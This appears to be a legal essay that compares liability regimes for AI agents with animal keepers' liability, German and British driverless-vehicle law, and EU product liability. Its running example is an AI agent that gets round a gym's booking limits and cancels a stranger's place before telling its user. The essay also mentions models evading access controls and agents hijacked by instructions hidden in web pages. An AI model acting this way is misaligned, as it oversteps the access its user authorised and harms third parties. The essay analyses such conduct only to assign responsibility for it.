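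Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes an animal's owner, or the person using it at the time, liable for damage it causes. The rule applies even if the animal has strayed or escaped, and the keeper's knowledge does not matter. It would be the simplest of these rules to apply to the booking case, because the agent was plainly acting for the user when it cancelled the place.

### When the duty ends

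Under the 1971 Act, a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. A man who dumps his dog in a wood is still responsible for what it does there. A passer-by who catches the dog to stop it doing damage, or to return it, does not become its keeper merely by holding it, so the man remains responsible. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976* has a similar rule, although it defines a keeper by possession alone.

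Parliament later created a way to transfer responsibility for stray horses in England. Someone who lawfully detains a horse that is on land without permission must tell the police within 24 hours. If nobody entitled to the horse claims it and pays for any damage within 96 hours, the detainer becomes its owner and keeper, and the previous keeper is no longer responsible for it.

In American law, a person can lose ownership of a wild animal while it is still dangerous. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Loss of ownership of wildlife* (2011), a person who has captured a wild animal loses ownership when it regains its natural liberty, unless they immediately set out to recapture it. An older case, described in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Conti v. ASPCA*, concerned an untrained sea lion that escaped after being brought from the west coast to the east. Someone caught it in a fish pond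 off New Jersey, and its former owner sued unsuccessfully to get it back. The captor of an escaped wild animal generally remains liable for the harm it does, even after losing ownership, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024). If liability depended on ownership alone, it would end just when nobody controlled the animal.

Under some American authority, the former possessor is no longer liable once an animal native to the area has returned to the wild. One more fox among the local foxes adds little risk, and it would be hard to prove which fox did the harm. An AI system has no natural habitat, but a similar argument could apply to a model whose weights thousands of people already hold, since one more loose copy makes little difference. That rule would be strange, because it would favour the developers who had distributed their models most widely.

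The English rule would work better for an agent that a company starts on a rented server and then forgets. The company would remain its keeper for as long as the agent ran, even if nobody there could still log in. The rule is less helpful when a developer publishes a model's weights. Everyone who downloads them possesses a new copy and would be its keeper, so the developer would be liable for that copy only if the developer still owned it, and the law on who owns weights is unsettled. The continuing duty also leaves somebody liable without giving them any way to stop the harm, which matters most for AI systems that escape or have no known owner.

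### Proposals to treat AI systems like animals

The early proposals concerned robots. Schaerer and colleagues argued in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, much as the owner of a domestic animal is. This is milder than strict liability, because an owner who supervised the machine with reasonable care would not be liable. The legal philosopher John Danaher quotes the proposal in *Are robots like animals?* (2019). Kelley and co-authors took up the idea in a 2010 article on liability in robotics, which Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) cites for the comparison between AI systems and pet dogs. Other writers have compared self-driving cars to dogs. Scherer suggested treating autonomous weapons and other risky systems as wild animals, and harmless systems or those with a proven safety record as domestic ones.

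*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) borrows most directly from animal law. It is about AI agents that commit crimes, sometimes by hiring people who do not know they are part of a crime. Krook suggests adapting the 1971 Act so that the user is the agent's keeper. An agent might belong to a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open-source model that had not gone through standard red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be responsible for the resulting harm, whatever they had intended.

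Krook's version departs from the Act in two ways. The Act makes keepers pay damages, whereas Krook is mainly concerned with criminal responsibility, where liability without fault is harder to defend. Krook also requires the keeper to know of the danger even when the species is dangerous, which the Act does not. Krook acknowledges that this creates a gap. If agents misbehave only rarely and at random, users will not know that theirs is dangerous, so they will not be liable. A law closer to the Act would make the keeper of a dangerous type of agent pay damages even without that knowledge.

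### What a species of AI would be

A court applying the Act's scheme to AI would first have to decide what counts as a species. The Act includes sub-species and varieties, so the category can be narrow. In the United States, a Restatement comment quoted in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) suggests that courts might in future distinguish even between the sexes of a species if one is unusually dangerous. "AI agents" would be too broad, because it would group an agent that tidies a calendar with one that can move money. A single model is a more natural choice, but its danger depends on what people connect it to. Claude could not have accessed the gym's waiting list from an ordinary chat window. The most sensible unit is probably a model together with its tools and access. On that definition, the user in the booking case helped to create the variety that did the harm.

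Sorting these varieties into wild and tame is harder. Lior argues that the line would be arbitrary because AI systems have no history of domestication. People program and train all of them for some task, so in a sense all are tame, yet even those with innocent purposes can be unpredictable. Another problem is that under the Act's test, a system would count as commonly domesticated once enough people used it, and could then no longer be a dangerous species, whatever damage it could do. A developer could free its customers from the stricter rules by selling more copies. Scherer suggests classifying systems by their risk and safety record, which would avoid this, although somebody would have to keep the record and decide what counts as proven.

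If an agent counted as tame, the claimant would have to identify the characteristic that caused the harm. An agent that looks for a loophole when the ordinary route is blocked resembles a horse that bolts when frightened. On the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*, the agent's keeper could be liable even if every similar agent would have done the same when blocked. But if every copy of a model took every available shortcut at all times, its keeper could use the cow example to argue that this was normal for the species.

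The booking case might fail earlier, because the only harm is a lost place in a fitness class. The American rules cover physical harm, and the English Act was written with harm to people, livestock and property in mind. Much of the harm that software agents do will be to data, money or opportunities, so a legislature borrowing the rule would have to define damage more widely.

### Whose knowledge counts

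Developers often publish a safety test report with a new model. Suppose the tests in one report show that the model sometimes gets round access controls when blocked. Under *Welsh*, a user who has read the report knows enough about the species, even if they have never seen their own agent misbehave. Under *Ford*, the user must also know the circumstances in which the behaviour appears. A report that the model evades controls when blocked would probably be specific enough, but a general warning that it "may take unexpected actions" looks more like the theoretical possibility that the court held insufficient.

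Most users will not have read the report. The Act requires that the characteristic was known "to that keeper", so the developer's knowledge does not count against the user. The American words "reason to know" might cover a business that received the report and ignored it, but it would be hard to extend them to someone who merely had an account. The user in the booking case may have had a more direct warning, because his agent had already found a way round the gym's limit on advance bookings. If he learned of this before the agent cancelled the stranger's place, he was in a similar position to an owner who knows that his dog has already bitten someone.

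Companies would be easier to hold liable. Under the Act, a keeper is treated as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew. The yard owner in *Ford* would have been treated as knowing whatever his groom knew about the horse, even though she was the one suing him. Similarly, if an engineer who ran a company's agents had read the test report, the company would be treated as having the necessary knowledge.

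The developer knows most about the model and might itself be a keeper, since it holds the weights and often runs the model on servers it controls. If so, a known-danger rule would discourage it from testing thoroughly, because any problem a test found would be evidence that it knew of the danger. Users would have a similar reason not to read test reports. The dangerous-species track avoids this problem because ignorance is no defence there. If a legislature wants to keep a knowledge requirement, it could at least require developers to test their models and treat the developers as knowing what proper tests would have found.

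### Design, copying and the limits of the analogy

In 2018 Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that robots should not be treated like animals. Part of their case is that robots differ from animals in moral status because they cannot suffer. On liability, they agree that makers and owners should not escape responsibility, but they think the comparison with animals gives the wrong reason. Owners influence an animal by training it, whereas manufacturers create the whole robot. People fully understand its circuits and write its instructions, and even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. They conclude that the law should hold people liable for robots because robots are manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable.

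Danaher replies that the contrast is overdrawn. People have selectively bred domestic animals for generations, and engineers assemble robots from parts and software that they did not make and do not fully understand. Understanding a mechanism also does not make someone responsible for it. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but they are not responsible for what the worm does. Danaher also thinks the comparison helps counter the argument that a machine's autonomy excuses its maker, since the law already holds people liable for animals that act on their own.

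Danaher is right about knowledge. The claim that programmers write a system's instructions looks especially weak for language models, whose weights are produced by training. But the objection about design does not depend on complete knowledge. A developer can retrain a model that looks for loopholes, and no one has comparable power over all the dogs of a breed. Lior makes a related point: an animal is unpredictable partly because it has needs of its own, while people build an AI system to serve a human purpose. Animal law can concentrate on the keeper because usually nobody else could have done much about the animal's character. A law that made the user the only keeper of an AI agent would leave out the developer, who is best able to change the agent.

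Danaher adds an argument about control that bears on any duty to switch an AI system off. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law could require owners to fit such devices to dangerous animals, and Danaher suggests that the main reason it doesn't is that this would be cruel. If AI systems cannot suffer, that objection does not apply to them, and the law can reasonably require more control over an AI agent than it would ever require over a dog.

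The other important difference is that AI systems come in copies. One Labrador's bite is little evidence about other Labradors, which is why liability at common law depends on what the keeper knew about the individual animal. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore largely the same tendencies. Krook makes a similar observation about punishing AI systems, noting that a user whose agent had been punished could open a new chat window and get the same behaviour. A well-documented incident involving one copy is therefore evidence about the others, wherever they are used. If each keeper still had one free bite, thousands of people could suffer the same harm before any keeper was liable.

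The copies differ in use because each has its own instructions, tools and stored information. A tendency that never shows in one household may appear in another where the agent can reach a booking system. *Mirvahedy*, which focuses on particular circumstances, is therefore a better guide than the search for a single vicious animal. Shared tendencies also change quickly. When a developer replaces the model behind a service, it is as if a breeder had exchanged every customer's dog overnight. What a keeper had learned about the old dog might no longer be true, and only the breeder would know what had changed.

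## Vehicle law: owners, keepers and the company behind the driving system

Unlike animals, which act on their own, every moving car had a human driver until recently. The first laws that made car owners pay for harm they had not caused therefore dealt with other people's careless driving. For driverless vehicles, Germany requires the keeper to arrange for somebody to supervise the vehicle, while Britain has chosen to make a company responsible for how the vehicle drives.

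### Paying for somebody else's driving

In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a case about a company's car, the Supreme Court of Florida treated a car as a "dangerous instrumentality", a thing that is not dangerous in itself but becomes so in use. An owner who lets somebody else take such a thing onto the public roads must pay for any harm that person causes by driving carelessly. This applies even if the driver was on a personal errand, when an employer's vicarious liability would not usually apply.

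New York reached a similar result by statute. Section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law makes a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who uses it with the owner's permission, express or implied. The courts presume that the driver had permission, so an owner who denies it has to produce evidence.

Both states consider more than title. Florida's courts exempt people who hold bare title, such as a seller who has handed over a car but keeps the title until the buyer finishes paying. In New York, someone who leases a car for their exclusive use for more than 30 days counts as an owner.

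Both rules depend on a careless driver, and a driverless car has none. A Florida statute treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, but that does not make software capable of negligence. The same difficulty arises in the booking case. If New York's rule covered AI models, the user would be the nearest thing to a driver, and Anthropic would be the owner who gave him permission. Anthropic would then be liable if the user carelessly gave the agent too much access, but perhaps not if the agent cancelled a stranger's place on its own.

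### Rental companies and the Graves Amendment

Owner liability was expensive for companies that rented out cars, because they owned thousands of vehicles that other people drove. It led some car makers' finance companies to stop offering leases in New York. In 2005 Congress overrode these state laws with the Graves Amendment. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is no longer liable merely "by reason of being the owner" for harm during the rental, provided that it was not itself negligent or guilty of a crime. States may still require rental companies to carry insurance.

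The exemption covers only liability that comes from ownership. A rental company that sends out a car with worn brakes, or hands the keys to a visibly drunk customer, can still be liable for its own carelessness.

Cloud providers that rent out servers for AI are in a similar position to car rental companies. When a customer installs an agent on a rented server, the provider usually knows little about what the agent is doing. If a state made the owners of AI hardware liable for everything that ran on it, cloud providers would have a good argument for a protection like the Graves Amendment.

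The argument is weaker for a company that rents out access to a model. A car rental company gives up control when the customer drives away, but Anthropic kept control because it was running Claude while the agent worked on the gym's website. An exemption modelled on the Graves Amendment would protect such a company from claims based only on its ownership of the weights. Like a rental company that hires out a car with worn brakes, a company that knew its model tended to get round access controls and did nothing about it would not be protected.

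### The German keeper's liability

Section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable if the operation of the vehicle kills or injures somebody or damages property. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) describes the keeper as the person who uses the vehicle for their own account and has the power to decide what happens to it. The paper translates the German word, *Halter*, as "owner", but a keeper need not hold title to the vehicle. When somebody buys a car on credit, the bank typically holds title until the loan is repaid, but the buyer is the keeper because they run and maintain the car.

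As with strict liability for animals, the reasoning is that anyone who brings a source of danger onto the roads and benefits from it should bear the cost of any harm it causes. The keeper escapes liability if the cause was *force majeure*, an extraordinary external event. The German parliament's research service explains in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that keepers cannot normally rely on this exception by blaming a technical defect or a mistake by the vehicle's automation, because such failures are part of the risk of running the vehicle. California's AB 316 rules out a similar excuse but, unlike section 7, does not itself give the victim a claim.

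The Act's rules are stricter for vehicles that drive themselves. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour are normally exempt from section 7, but a slow shuttle bus loses the exemption while it is driving autonomously. If the damage results from automated or autonomous driving, the cap on the keeper's strict liability also doubles, to ten million euros for death and injury and two million for property.

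If somebody uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and permission, that person is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper is also liable if their own fault made the unauthorised use possible, for example because they left the keys in the door. The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* applies this rule to hacking and concludes that a keeper who did not carelessly let the attacker in is generally not responsible, even if the vehicle was already on the road. A comparable rule would matter for AI agents because outsiders can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The user would not be liable unless they had, for instance, ignored a security update.

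An injured person can normally also claim against the driver, whom the Act presumes to have been at fault. For driverless vehicles, German law instead provides for a *technical supervisor*, who watches over the vehicle from inside or outside. The Act does not presume that the supervisor was at fault, so a claimant has to prove that the supervisor was careless. This makes the keeper's strict liability more important.

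### The German duty to supervise

Section 7 only makes the keeper pay. In 2021 Germany added a duty to control vehicles that can drive without a human driver inside an approved area (level 4 automation). The rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, with the main duties in sections 1d to 1f. Most of the wording comes from a government bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), although parliament altered several clauses before passing it.

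Under section 1f, the keeper must keep the vehicle roadworthy and environmentally compliant, and in doing so must:

- see that the systems needed for autonomous driving are regularly maintained
- take precautions so that people comply with traffic rules that are not about driving, such as wearing seat belts
- ensure that somebody carries out the tasks of the technical supervisor

The government's draft would have required the keeper to carry out the supervisor's tasks. Parliament changed this to a duty to ensure that the tasks are carried out, as shown in the Bundesrat's list of the changes, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). An English summary, the Library of Congress' *Germany*, is closer to the draft, describing the keeper as acting as the supervisor and able to delegate the role. The change suits companies such as bus operators,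 which cannot be supervisors themselves because the role requires a natural person. The operator hires somebody to do the work but must still ensure that it is done.

The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must be able to do the driving by itself, and the law specifies when it has to stop and ask:

1. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a "minimal risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.
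2. It must propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and approves it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre of their own, the vehicle must check it, and must refuse and stop if it would endanger people.

The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous driving at once when the vehicle signals the need, respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle enters the minimal risk condition. If the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must stop without waiting for instructions. Parliament added a requirement that passengers also be able to switch off the autonomous driving.

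The agent in the booking case did nearly the opposite, acting first and reporting afterwards. An agent built to the German standard would have stopped when the only way forward was to remove another customer, described the options and waited for the user to choose. The user could still have chosen badly, but the decision would have been his. He also wouldn't have to approve every step, because the agent would continue by itself as long as it had a permissible way to proceed. It would be hard for the agent to recognise when it no longer had one. Signs and painted lines mark many of the limits in traffic law, but a booking website that lets one customer remove another gives no similar warning that the agent has reached a limit.

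A keeper can supervise a vehicle only if the manufacturer has made supervision possible, so section 1f also places duties on manufacturers. They must assess the vehicle's risks, demonstrate a sufficiently secure radio link, write an operating manual and offer training that covers the supervisor's tasks. They must show the authorities that the vehicle's electronics are protected against attack for as long as it is in operation. If they detect tampering, they must report it and act. When the vehicle changes hands, the keeper's duties pass to the next keeper, but the manufacturer must still keep the vehicle secure.

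The two sets of duties depend closely on each other when it comes to data storage. Section 1g requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position, its speed, its software version and any commands sent from outside, when there is an accident, a near miss, a fault or an intervention by the supervisor. Parliament noticed that a keeper could hardly do this alone, so it also required the manufacturer to equip the vehicle to make storage possible. It gave crash victims a right to obtain the data from the keeper if they need them for a claim. Ohio's HB 469 would require owners to maintain "proper oversight" of an AI system but would not require developers to supply the controls or records needed for that oversight.

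Germany also enforces the duty before an accident happens. A manufacturer needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and the vehicle may drive only in an area that the responsible authority has approved. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can ask the keeper for the stored data and for the supervisor's name and qualifications. If an authority revokes a permit, the revocation takes effect immediately, even if the holder appeals. After an accident, a keeper who neglected these duties may also be liable under the Civil Code, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. The liability ceilings in the Road Traffic Act do not apply to claims under the Civil Code.

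### Who can afford to be a keeper

A government ordinance of 2022 fills in the details. *In pole position*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, explains that the keeper must carry out an extended check before each departure and a full inspection every 90 days. The technical supervisor needs a technician's qualification or a degree in a subject such as mechanical engineering, as well as a driving licence and training on the particular vehicle. Staff with somewhat lower qualifications may help. Ashurst points out that the ordinance doesn't make clear what counts as a "departure", which could make a large difference to a shuttle bus that sets off forty times a day.

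*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry's association Bitkom, calls the fixed 90-day inspection disproportionate because autonomous vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults and already undergo other inspections. It also considers the test drive in the pre-departure check unnecessary. Bitkom is probably right that a fixed interval suits some vehicles badly. But self-diagnosis finds only the faults its designers thought of, and an inspection by somebody else is one of the few ways to find the others. The same applies to an AI agent that reports on its own conduct.

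Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that someone who merely wants a car for their own use could hardly meet these requirements, and that the law seems to be meant for commercial keepers. In its bill, the government also assumed that private citizens would not keep such vehicles in the foreseeable future. It estimated that compliance would cost commercial keepers about 10.5 million euros a year and manufacturers only about 300,000, before application fees. Most of the cost of control therefore falls on the keeper, although the manufacturer designs the driving system.

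CMS finds no insurance requirement specific to autonomous vehicles, but Ashurst and the Library of Congress both report that the keeper must also insure the technical supervisor's liability. The second view is more convincing because the 2021 law amended the Compulsory Insurance Act as well as the Road Traffic Act. Without that cover, a supervisor employed on an engineer's salary could face a claim for millions.

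Nobody has yet tested these rules in everyday traffic. The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit, although public transport companies were running trials in many cities under separate permissions. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen hoped to launch driverless taxis for business customers during 2026. Manufacturers seem to be losing interest in less ambitious systems for private buyers, which drive themselves in limited conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both announced early in 2026 that they would drop these systems from their flagship models because they were expensive and few customers wanted them. In spring 2026 Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act again, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the upper house. The *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes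 und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) simplified the terminology for automated driving, among other changes.

The German scheme is the clearest existing example of a keeper with an express duty to control an autonomous machine, but it works on the assumption that the keeper is a business with trained staff. A hospital or bank that ran AI agents could reasonably bear a similar duty, but the man who wanted a place in a fitness class could not have employed an engineer to watch his agent. A law requiring this would in practice have banned him from using the agent.

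### Britain's insurers and authorised companies

Britain has one law on compensating victims of automated vehicle accidents and another on who is responsible for the driving. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, even if no one was at fault. The victim can be the vehicle's own user, whom ordinary liability insurance would not cover for a crash they caused. If the vehicle belongs to a public body that is exempt from compulsory insurance, the owner pays instead.

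The insurer may reduce or refuse payment to an insured person who altered the software without permission, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was critical to safety. This duty of control is modest, since it requires one thing within the user's power and the penalty is the loss of their own cover. The insurer still pays other victims, but may be able to recover some of the money from the person who neglected the update.

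Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may not drive itself on the road until a company has applied for its authorisation and become the *authorised self-driving entity*. The company will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and it has a general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle falls short, regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation.

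The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the vehicle is driving itself, this person generally commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness, and must take over when the vehicle gives a proper warning. For journeys with no such person, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. That operator resembles the German keeper with its technical supervisor, but its duty comes from its licence rather than from keeping the vehicle.

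The authorised company is responsible to the regulator. The Act does not make it pay victims directly, and they still claim from the insurer under the 2018 Act. The regulator can therefore hold the company responsible for bad driving even if nobody has been hurt, and the insurer can compensate a victim before anyone has worked out why the vehicle crashed.

Much of this is not yet in force. The compensation rules of the 2018 Act have applied since April 2021. The 2024 Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when ministers make further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward a permit scheme for small driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, the full system of authorised companies and protected users would not be operating in December 2026.

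Applying the British approach to AI agents would start with identifying a company willing to vouch for the agent's behaviour. In the booking case there may have been no such company, because the user had combined the model and the tool himself. A British-style law would either keep that combination off the market or make somebody take responsibility for it. Keeping it off the market would be hard to enforce, since OpenClaw is free to download and alter.

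### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have had to divide responsibility without a scheme of this kind. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

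McGee settled with the victims. Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, arguing that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he had admitted looking away from the road.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million. It also awarded 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about 243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

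A single jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and the punitive damages, which make up most of the total, are the part most vulnerable on appeal. The division of fault is more instructive. McGee was the car's owner, keeper and driver, and he clearly had a duty to watch the road. The jury still held Tesla partly responsible, because a manufacturer can affect how likely a supervisor is to pay attention. An AI developer that advertises an agent as able to work unattended could face a similar argument if it later blamed the user for not checking each step.

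### One crash under three laws

Suppose a finance company holds title to a driverless taxi and leases it to a fleet company, which runs it with no one in the driving seat. The software makes an error at a junction and the taxi injures a cyclist. The fleet company has carried out every inspection and installed every update. The British column assumes the 2024 Act is fully in force.

| | Florida | Germany | Britain |
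|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first? | Nobody automatically, apart from any no-fault medical cover; the cyclist must establish a claim | The fleet company's insurer, because the fleet company is the keeper | The vehicle's insurer |
| Who had to supervise? | No special rule requires a human supervisor; the fleet company must take ordinary care | The fleet company, through a technical supervisor | The licensed operator, while the authorised company answers for how the taxi drives |
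| Who pays in the end? | Most likely the manufacturer, if the cyclist proves a defect | The manufacturer if the insurer can recover from it; otherwise the insurer, and keepers through their premiums | The manufacturer if the insurer can recover from it; otherwise the insurer, and policyholders through their premiums |

The finance company, the only party with title, does not appear in the table. In Florida the Graves Amendment protects it, in Germany it is not the keeper, and in Britain the claim goes to the insurer. The cyclist does worst in Florida, where the older rule would have made the owner pay for a careless driver but may not apply to faulty software. In Germany and Britain the cyclist receives money quickly, and companies dispute the software among themselves later.

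### Getting the money back from the manufacturer

That later dispute determines whether the driving system's designer has a financial reason to improve it. In theory, a German insurer that has paid a victim can recover the money from the manufacturer under the rules on defective products, but Pütz and colleagues found several practical obstacles.

The insurer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the crash. With software, this takes engineering expertise that motor insurers have not needed, because human error caused over 90 per cent of accidents. It also takes data, and in the Benavides case an expert for the plaintiffs had to recover important crash data from the car's computer.

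When the study appeared, German product liability law also excluded many losses. It did not cover damage to property used mainly for business, such as a lorry or a bus. It was unclear how the law treated defects introduced by software updates after the sale, and claims expired ten years after the product reached the market. A rule excluding property damage of up to 500 euros mattered less, because such claims made up only 0.43 per cent of motor insurers' liability payouts in 2015.

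Insurers may also not want to win claims against manufacturers. If manufacturers ended up paying for most crashes, car owners would need less motor insurance and insurers would lose much of their business. If an insurer does not pursue the manufacturer, the keeper cannot force the insurer to do so and may lose a no-claims discount because of a software fault. Pütz and colleagues propose obliging insurers to pursue these claims for their customers and making defects easier to prove.

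The legal scholar Christian Armbrüster, whom Pütz and colleagues cite, thinks it matters little in practice whether manufacturers or insurers bear the cost of accidents, because car owners pay either way, through the price of the car or through their premiums. Pütz and colleagues disagree. If manufacturers bear the cost, a car with unreliable software becomes more expensive than its competitors, which gives its maker a reason to test it more carefully. If insurers spread the cost among all keepers, that reason largely disappears. This argument is convincing as long as buyers can choose between manufacturers and notice the difference in price.

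More recent evidence supports this, though it is thin. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported in May 2026 that insurers often fail to recover from manufacturers because of the burden of proof and limited access to system data. No level 4 vehicle holds an operating permit, so this experience cannot come from ordinary driverless traffic. The new EU product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and makes some defects easier to prove, which should remove part of the problem, but it does not address an insurer's reluctance to sue.

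An insurer for AI agents would meet the same obstacles sooner. After a crash, the keeper still has the car, and an expert can examine its computer. When an agent runs on a developer's servers, the developer may hold from the start much of the evidence about what the model did, and it is also the company the insurer would want to sue.

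## Product liability: the maker's duties after sale

Motor insurers struggle to win recovery claims against manufacturers under product liability, the law on defective goods. This law is tied to property because it applies only to products, which traditionally meant movable things that could be sold. But the liable party has usually already sold the product. A car manufacturer, for example, remains liable for badly designed brakes after the buyer takes title.

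The buyer can rarely detect a bad design and can never change it, while the manufacturer chose the design, had the chance to test it, and can spread the cost of accidents through the price. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern production fairly. The directive makes manufacturers liable, and in some circumstances importers and distributors, but not owners. The preamble cites an owner's failure to install a safety update as an example of something beyond the manufacturer's control.

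An AI developer often keeps ownership of its model and sells only access. This makes little difference under product law, because the developer's liability comes from having made the system.

### Three kinds of defect

Product claims usually fall into three groups, which Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* sets out:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a fault in a particular item, such as a flaw in the glass that makes one bottle of soda explode.
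- A *design defect* is a danger in the design itself, so every item has it.
- A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a risk.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI models because the copies are identical, although a corrupted file might count as one. A model's tendency to get round obstacles looks more like a design defect, even though it came from training and no engineer chose it. If the developer knew of the tendency and didn't disclose it, the model may also have a warning defect. In the booking case, a warning could have led the user to limit his agent's access, but the customer who lost the place would never have seen the warning.

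The European directive uses one test for all three. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, what other products they will connect to it, and whether it can keep learning. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not protect itself by telling customers that its agent may take unexpected actions.

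A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This suits AI better than the rule for animals, which depends on whether the individual animal is vicious, because proof of a defect in one copy of a model could help everyone harmed by another copy. The developer could still argue that the fault came from the tools connected to the first copy.

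### Software as a product

The directive covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive. Today's AI models therefore start under the old rules, but a large enough change to a model in effect makes it a new product, which would probably bring it under the new rules.

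Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, and the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer might argue that the harm came from information rather than software. That argument is much weaker for an agent that deletes somebody's files, because the damage comes from running the program.

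The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A supplier who charges nothing is still acting commercially if they take users' personal data in exchange, for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds excluded software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that software.

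OpenClaw's programmers would not be liable if they supplied it outside any business. No company would have become responsible for its defects by building it into a product, because a private user combined it with Claude. Anthropic could still be liable for a defect in Claude, which it supplies commercially.

### How updates extend the maker's liability

Under traditional product law, a manufacturer is not liable if it can show that the defect probably arose after the product left its possession. The European Union has kept this defence except for several kinds of defect that arise while the product is within the "manufacturer's control".

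Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control of a product if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it is merely able to supply updates, directly or through another company. While control lasts, the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by its software and updates, by connected digital services, by substantial modifications, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

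Suppose a developer launches an agent in January 2027. An update in March makes the agent more persistent, and in June it bypasses an access control and deletes a stranger's family photographs. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe. Suppose instead that the January version already had the weakness, and that the developer had a fix ready in April but did not release it. The developer would then have trouble defending itself, because it withheld an update needed for safety. If it did release the fix and the user ignored it, the developer has a defence to the extent that the defect is the missing update.

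Control also affects whether a developer can argue that a defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers cannot rely on what experts knew at launch. Every published incident adds to what the developer could have discovered. The company's own knowledge does not matter, so it gains nothing by testing less, whereas an animal's keeper might gain by not investigating if liability depends on knowing of the danger.

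A manufacturer does not consent to its product being connected to someone else's tool merely by making the connection technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. Anthropic would not have become responsible for OpenClaw just because OpenClaw could work with its models, but it could have if it had presented OpenClaw as part of its own product.

The preamble states that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. Under the directive, a developer may leave a dangerous model unrepaired and pay for the damage, and an injured person cannot demand a repair or have the model switched off. The directive gives the developer a financial reason to keep control of the model but does not require it to.

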